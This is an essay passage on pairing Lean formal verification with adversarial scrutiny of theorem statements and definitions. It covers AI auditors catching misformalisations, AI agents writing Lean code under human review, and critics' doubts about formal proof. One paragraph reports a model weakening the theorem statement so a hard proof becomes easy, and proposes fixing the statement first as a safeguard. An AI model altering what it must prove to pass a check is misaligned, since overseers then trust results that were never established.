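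Formal verification and adversarial dialogue help each other most when a proof depends on an unstated hypothesis. A theorem that is false without the missing condition can't be proved in Lean, so the condition has to appear in the statement or in a definition. The challenger can then examine the statement and definitions instead of the whole proof.

### Questioning the statement and leaving the steps to Lean

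This suggests a division of labour, which *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes as a person checking the short, readable part of an argument while a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. The challenger makes the same moves as before, but applies them to definitions and statements.

- Compare the hypotheses one by one. Any condition that appears in Lean but not in the paper may be an unstated hypothesis. Any condition that appears only in the paper may mean that Lean proved something else.
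- Ask for an object that satisfies every hypothesis, with a formal proof that it does. This rules out a vacuous theorem, and would at once expose a claim about simple groups of order 396.
- Test each definition on cases with known answers. A formal definition of "polyhedron" should include the cube, and someone should decide deliberately whether it includes the picture frame.
- Remove a hypothesis and ask for a counterexample. If the theorem remains provable, the hypothesis is unnecessary or another one already implies it.
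- Print the list of axioms and look for anything besides the standard ones.

Browning and colleagues used some of these moves in the instructions for their AI auditors, telling them to look for subtle errors in the statement and its definitions, test special cases, and treat an easy proof or disproof as a sign of misformalisation. The auditors found problems in 18 of 50 papers or translations that experts had already reviewed. False alarms are less of a problem here than in prose, because the auditor can often support an objection with a small formal proof.

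*Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a larger project that combined the two checks. The authors chose the definitions and targets, and AI agents wrote all the Lean code. Several AI models then reviewed every main result, and the authors corrected or narrowed statements that the reviews found to be overstated. The agents also had to record any counterexamples and failed approaches, including false, vacuous or circular ones. Published accounts of dialogues usually leave out such failures.

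Even when a computer checks a proof, the statement and definitions that people must read can be long. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines. Reading these definitions is far easier than reading the proof, but it still takes an expert substantial work, and an error in any of them could change the theorem. There is less to check as more definitions enter mathlib, where many people review and use them.

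Settling the statement before a model starts on the proof also helps. If the same model writes both, it can make a difficult proof easier by changing the statement, as happened in the compiler project. If a person approves the statement first and a separate program checks that it has not changed, the model has to prove that statement or report that it cannot.

### Whether a correct proof is a valuable one

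Some critics object to relying on formal proof even when the formal statement is right. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) defend the view, which they first set out with Alan Perlis in 1979, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after people have read, criticised, taken apart and generalised it. A formal proof that nobody has studied has not been through this process, and DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's October release "a sterile repository of dead logical artifacts".

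Their article begins with a question from Lambda, a pupil in Lakatos's dialogue: "How do we know that proof checking is always accurate?" Nobody knows for certain that it is, but the kernel is small, many people have examined it, and independent programs can repeat its checks. In most formal proofs, a mistake in the statement is more likely than a mistake in the checking.

Their point about value is stronger. Formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. A correct proof can teach nobody anything, while Heawood got the five-colour result from Kempe's faulty proof, and Cauchy's faulty proof led mathematicians to uniform convergence.

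The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority and, not having studied OpenAI's results, does not claim to know that they are true. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* is more optimistic, and suggests that people can use the effort they save on checking steps to judge whether a result is significant and its proof insightful.
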